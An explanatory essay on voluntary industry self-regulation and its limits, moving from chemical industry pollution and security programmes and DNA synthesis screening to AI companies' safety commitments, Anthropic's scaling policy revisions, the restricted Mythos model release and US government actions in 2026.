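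Economists would expect such a scheme to attract the wrong companies and then fail to change them. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses three problems. Adverse selection means companies with poor records join to benefit from the scheme's reputation. Moral hazard means members make little effort because nobody can see what they do. Free riding means companies outside the scheme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Other scholars thought embarrassment among peers, shared values and practical advice could make such a scheme work without penalties.

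### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested these views in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions data that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

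King and Lenox weighted emissions of each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. The weight was the inverse of the quantity that triggers an emergency report after a spill. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's score was the standardised gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and a firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size. They counted a firm as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

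Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014), a small gap given that the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. A second method, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, gave an estimate in the same direction that was not statistically significant, but it could only detect a change in the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement, as King and Lenox note.

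The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Responsible Care may have helped by directing public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. The study does not cover whether members had fewer accidents or handled them better.

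King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another's safety. Joseph Rees studied the institute and judged it highly successful. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less. It also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while Responsible Care had no comparable backing. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

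### From a security code to federal rules

The association, by then the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme after 2001. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports an industry representative's reply when the study's findings attracted attention again that year. The representative said that a new management system and a mandatory security programme, which outsiders would verify, had replaced the old codes. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable, and compared it favourably with the optional measures in other industries. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King mentions a federal report that credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

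"Mandatory" here meant required for membership in the association. This was much stricter than the earlier self-assessment, but a company could still avoid the requirement by leaving or never joining. In 1996 roughly nine in ten of the firms King and Lenox studied were outside Responsible Care. They were mostly smaller, but a small plant can store enough of a dangerous chemical to attract a terrorist.

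Binding rules followed in 2007 with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which applied to high-risk facilities whether or not their owners belonged to a trade association. Facilities had to report the dangerous chemicals they held, carry out a security plan and admit federal inspectors. The government also checked workers for links to terrorism. According to the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the programme, facilities increased their security measures by almost 60 percent, but this figure does not measure how many attacks were prevented.

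Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties. In July 2023 the House passed another extension, but the Senate left for its summer recess without taking it up, as HSToday recounts in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The legal authority expired, and about 3,300 facilities no longer had to follow the rules. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect them or enforce their security plans. Four months later Murray, CISA's head of chemical security, pointed out in the post *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

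CISA encouraged companies to keep their precautions in place and offered them a voluntary programme called ChemLock. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* (2023) reports that the agency did not consider ChemLock a substitute for the rules. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, warned that the danger grew with every day of the lapse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023).

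The industry's associations had also asked for the rules to continue. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes the American Chemistry Council and a group representing makers of specialty chemicals. Patriotism and fear of an attack may partly explain this, but companies also have a commercial reason. A company that has already paid for fences and guards gains little when the government spares its competitors the same expense.

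When nobody could compel facilities to maintain their security any longer, the inspections that would have shown how many relaxed it also stopped. Fences and cameras probably stayed in place, but checks on new workers are easier to neglect, and a company could not check a name against the government's terrorism records by itself.

### Why DNA companies check their orders

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, and receives the physical molecule by post. This saves researchers a great deal of work, but someone might also obtain part of a dangerous virus this way without having access to the virus. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, reports that a Guardian reporter ordered a segment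 of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat. Such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but a skilled person might use it to rebuild a virus or make another microbe more harmful.

Companies check both the sequence and the customer, because a terrorist might order the same gene as a vaccine laboratory, and a respectable-looking buyer might place an alarming order. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, credit private organisations with the first steps, including screening software that companies could use voluntarily in the mid-2000s.

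In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. They screen the complete sequence of every gene order against public databases and the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens. The protocol's other four components, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, are checking customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting suspicious orders, and obeying the relevant regulations. The guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2010, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, was also voluntary.

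### Eighty percent of what?

The consortium's founders said they represented about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium has since grown, and a notice on the industry site SynBioBeta still gives its share as about 80 percent. Both figures come from the consortium and measure capacity, not the proportion of companies that screen. If five large members had 80 percent of capacity and 45 small non-members had the rest, nine in ten companies would be outside the scheme.

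For someone looking for a careless supplier, the number of companies that screen matters more than their share of capacity. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, set a goal of having more than 80 percent of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. This was still a goal 17 years after the consortium claimed 80 percent of capacity.

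Suppose that goal has been met, the companies that screen never make a mistake, and a would-be attacker picks suppliers at random. Each order then has a 20 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The attacker may not get five attempts if the police visit after the first refusal. But an attacker who knows which companies do not screen will succeed on the first order.

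For this reason Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave some doubt about which suppliers might let an order through. This precaution is sensible, but it would also make it harder for honest customers to avoid careless suppliers. Companies that spend money on screening would then get less commercial benefit from it.

Screening costs money and can delay legitimate orders, because the software produces false alarms that trained staff have to review. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge less or deliver faster. The consortium cannot stop such a supplier, and expelling a member for inadequate screening would only increase the number of companies outside the consortium.

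### Federal money as leverage

The American government first tried to influence suppliers through their customers. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that followed its rules. Suppliers attested to their own compliance, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) explains. The requirement was originally due to begin in October 2024, and parts of it were later due in April 2025.

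This was a clever way to reward restraint, since a supplier that refused to screen would lose a large group of customers. But on 5 May 2025, nine days after the April date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The same order suspended some federally funded pathogen research. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. Suppliers that had prepared for the first rules had to wait to learn what the new ones would require.

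The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. To sell to federally funded researchers, suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence. They must also verify customers, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test screening systems and suppliers independently, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' own claims about their screening.

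The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Because no company receives an order to screen, these machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False claims of compliance may also bring liability under the law on fraud against the government. These penalties are serious for a university but matter little to a company or individual that uses only private money. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but the policy doesn't require it, so a supplier with only private customers can keep undercutting those that screen.

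### Companies that ask for a law

In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI helped to organise the letter, so it is not a neutral source on how broad the support was. Even so, leaders in both industries asked for a law after their companies had spent years running their own schemes.

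Two bills were before Congress in late 2026, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The House bill dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to combine the two bills into a law covering every supplier, whoever its customers are. It hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

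Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. An established company with its own screening department could welcome rules that are expensive for a new competitor. The complaint about undercutting may still be valid, but this risk is a reason to watch how Congress writes the law.

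An American law would not directly govern a foreign company selling to foreign customers. Hopkins thinks that access to the American market could still lead suppliers elsewhere to screen, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. This seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for a small supplier with only local customers, the kind an attacker might look for.

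### When companies keep their promises

A government that cannot yet pass a law may want to know how to make voluntary commitments effective. Short and Toffel (2010) studied this question in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They treated a facility's commitment to regulate itself as initially symbolic, then tested whether its compliance practices and results improved.

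Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance, which regulators most want to reform, were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helped and threats did not, possibly because a company that volunteers already has some wish to behave well, and inspections help sustain that wish when money is short. A company that signs under threat may mainly want the regulator to leave it alone. This fits the European environmental agreements, where the threat of legislation weakened once companies had signed.

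The study was not an experiment, however. Regulators choose which companies to inspect and threaten, and they presumably threaten those they already distrust. The result also concerns only threats at the moment a company makes its promise, so it does not mean that penalties are useless, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The practical lesson for an official with limited staff is probably to put less effort into frightening companies into signing and more into checking what they do next.

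### How far pollution is a guide to security

Researchers know a lot about pollution because factories have to report it every year, but security has no equivalent measure. King and Lenox did not use accidents to judge companies because accidents are too rare to reveal much, and terrorist attacks are rarer still. A chemical plant with poor guards or a DNA company with poor screening can go for decades without an incident. Companies are therefore probably at least as tempted to make promises about security and do little as they were under Responsible Care, and the neglect would be harder to detect.

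Average performance is also a worse measure of a security programme than of a pollution programme. If half the factories on a river halve their waste, the water gets cleaner even if the others change nothing. But an attacker can still order from DNA suppliers that don't screen, even if half the industry does. Chemical plant security falls somewhere between the two, because guarding a plant protects the people who live next to it even if the attacker chooses another target.

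There are some reasons to expect DNA companies to do better than the chemical firms did. Five of them held most of the market in 2009, so the consortium is more like the nuclear operators' institute than an industry of 1,500 firms. Very few customers want a dangerous sequence, so refusing those orders costs little in lost sales, although checking the rest is expensive. A supplier could also expect ruin if DNA used in an attack were traced back to it. These reasons apply mainly to the large companies that joined early, and much less to an obscure company that expects nobody to trace an order back to it.

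Short and Toffel's findings need the most care when applied from chemicals to DNA synthesis. The facilities they studied already had legal duties under the Clean Air Act, and inspectors could act on what they found. High-risk chemical plants were in a similar position until July 2023. A DNA supplier that sells only to private American customers has no general legal duty to screen, so an inspector who found that it was not screening would have nothing to enforce.

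## What AI companies promised and what they did, 2019–2026

AI companies, like DNA synthesis companies, began to restrain themselves before any law required it. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what they find, and to stop if the danger is too great. Testing and reporting take money and staff time, but a company that stops can lose its place in the market, so promises to stop have been rarer and have come with more conditions.

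### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. No government had asked it to wait. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

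OpenAI withheld its model until November, but in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. OpenAI's restraint therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months instead of nine.

OpenAI said it had found minimal evidence of misuse by the time it released the larger models. The danger may have been small, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed because machine-written text is hard to trace. The delay did give OpenAI and its research partners time to study possible harms.

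A staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first let people use the model on hosted servers but withheld its weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy. The weights leaked 12 days later.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

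In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to publish their models' abilities and limits, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images.

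The companies accepted a general duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments specified a test result that would require a company to withhold a model. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the commitments did not cover. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

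At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They explicitly promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and the commitments contained no penalties.

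### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

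The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score is not evidence that signing changed anything, and the pattern is the opposite of the one in Responsible Care, which attracted the chemical industry's heavier polluters.

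The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its main text, but only 17 percent fits the individual results. Poor security would undermine every other form of restraint, because withholding a model achieves little if someone steals it.

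However, the study's scores reflected only what companies chose to disclose, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company may have good defences and good reasons not to describe them. The scoring was also generous in places. Eight companies that made no image or audio models received all four points for labelling such content. Apple earned only four points in total.

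Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, test their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had already made its own promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its own requirements.

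The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it changed what would trigger them. A model's ability to replicate and operate autonomously had automatically required stricter safeguards, but now led to further tests and faster preparation instead. Anthropic also extended the maximum time between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It tightened the policy, however, by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

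In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had prompted it to build better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The review is the company's own account, and it mentions no case where the policy led to a pause.

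Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic gave a version of the holdout problem as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

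Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards that future models might need, such as security against the most capable governments, were probably more than any single company could provide.

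Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the policy defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
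- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If Anthropic had a highly capable model and a rival with weak safeguards were a month behind, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and not all its competitors would be careful. Yet commercial pressure to go ahead would be greatest in this situation. Anthropic concedes that even in the other cases, it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

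The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a risky decision than under the old policy, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop.

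### Was the promise broken?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the change, points out that earlier versions specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that people could easily have thought the commitments were irrevocable, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

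A critic replying to the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

The policy's text permitted the revision, but a promise gives little protection against competition if the company can withdraw it when competition intensifies. People who relied on what employees told them had reason to feel misled. But Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it faced a decision to pause, which was better than keeping a promise on paper that it did not expect to honour. It has revised the policy several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force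 from July, still has an appendix on competitors.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier made allowances in their policies for what rivals might do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep stronger protections than the rival.

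The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and says the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. Outsiders could check whether a rival's release had given OpenAI grounds to use its clause, but would find it harder to tell when Google DeepMind was relying on its own clause.

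Each clause is reasonable for a company worried about acting alone. Together, they mean one careless developer could give all three companies a reason to do less, and each could then cite the other two companies.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. None of the capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy specifically concerned hacking, so the decision seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

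According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

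It therefore gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These included launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Like the recombinant DNA pause, this restriction had a practical purpose, but it let defenders use the dangerous technology while everyone else waited.

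By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much the restriction improved safety.

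### How dangerous the model was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw in software from that of developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw in an attack.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had found little difference between the two models because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's government-run AI Security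 Institute also reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks.

The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also led to a surge in spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with equal funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

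These findings support restricting attackers' access to the model more strongly than they support Anthropic's broader claims. An attacker needs a working exploit to break into a computer, and the model had clearly become better at producing them. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would probably have to repair software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

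### What Anthropic and its partners stood to gain

Anthropic lost sales by holding back the model. It also offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use presumably cost less to provide than its list price.

Anthropic also benefited. Partners could keep using the model after their free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The announcement also advertised the company's technical lead. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which also combined publicity about a model's power with restricted access. Limited computing power may also have been a factor. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* notes that each additional request now has a real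 cost, so a company short of chips gives up less by limiting its customers.

The partners' praise for the model is useful evidence, but they had interests of their own. They could repair their products before competitors had the same tool, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks Anthropic was warning about.

Anthropic had more evidence for its warnings than OpenAI had for its fears about GPT-2, which were largely predictions. Anthropic could point to specific flaws that maintainers had since repaired, and outside testers confirmed much of the improvement. But a private company chose which organisations could defend themselves early. Even after the June expansion, the programme included about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. It suggested that an independent body might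 eventually be better suited to run the work.

### The general release in June

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

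The two announcements conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of answering them. Blocking a subject is simpler than telling defenders from attackers, which Anthropic had said was an unsolved problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners.

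But Fable 5 still had the underlying abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* warned that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards. Public safety now depended on nobody getting round the filters, whereas in April outsiders had been unable to use the model at all. Anthropic had kept this class of model from the public for nine weeks, much less than the six to 12 months it expected many competitors to need to catch up. Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which the company later restored.

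Anthropic continued to restrict the hacking abilities. Access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The restraint that lasted limited who could use one ability, and Anthropic could maintain it while selling the rest of the model to everyone.

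### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed Sakana AI.

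Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had both made the White House commitments in 2023. Because Google did not sign, the signatories could not count on restraint even among the leading American developers.

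The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which leaves a company considerable room to refuse. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but did not specify when they would have to use them. In that respect the promise is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which required companies to set thresholds.

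The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), calls for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the Canadian copy, but the declaration creates no body to carry it out. It does commit signatories to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so how much it constrains them depends largely on what those authorities require.

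### When a published promise becomes enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic also cites New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples of governments starting to require such frameworks.

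A law of this kind applies even to companies that refuse to sign declarations, including Google and Meta. It also addresses one weakness that Wang and colleagues found, by requiring a company to publish its framework and allowing penalties if the company ignores it. But the company still writes the framework and can revise it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. If a developer included a promise to pause in its framework and later made the promise conditional, California could enforce only the conditional version. Penalties may also encourage companies to promise less.

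Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses its legal obligations under California's SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. California therefore may not be able to enforce the promises to delay in the policy's appendix on competitors.

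## American government requests to hold back AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. Both steps came within four weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Only OpenAI's restraint was voluntary, but what had just happened to Anthropic helps explain its decision.

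### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had already been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, before and after release, by agreement with the companies. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the administration's AI policy, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The procurement specialist Jessica Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

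After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, the administration began considering a more formal review. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

President Trump's power to compel companies to take part was doubtful. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the laws he might use and found none that clearly applied. The least implausible was the Defense Production Act of 1950, but it exists mainly to make industry produce what the country needs in an emergency, not to make companies hand over models for inspection. They proposed instead that companies voluntarily let CAISI test new models two or three weeks before general release. They expected companies to agree, partly because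 cooperation might avert a mandatory system.

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up.

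On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model met the threshold, give the government up to 30 days' access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would receive the model early.

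The draft that Trump refused to sign in May would have given the government 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Ninety days is a long time in the AI industry; Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Just Security describes the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing as another change made in June, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from a leaked copy of the May draft.

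The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to its other partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also moved the most important decision from a civilian standards agency to the NSA. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented it. Tillipman notes that CAISI kept testing models, but outsiders could no longer see the results.

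### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. It received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5.21 p.m. that Friday.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a notice takes effect at once, without public comment, whereas the Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules that apply to everyone. The department had previously used these notices to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

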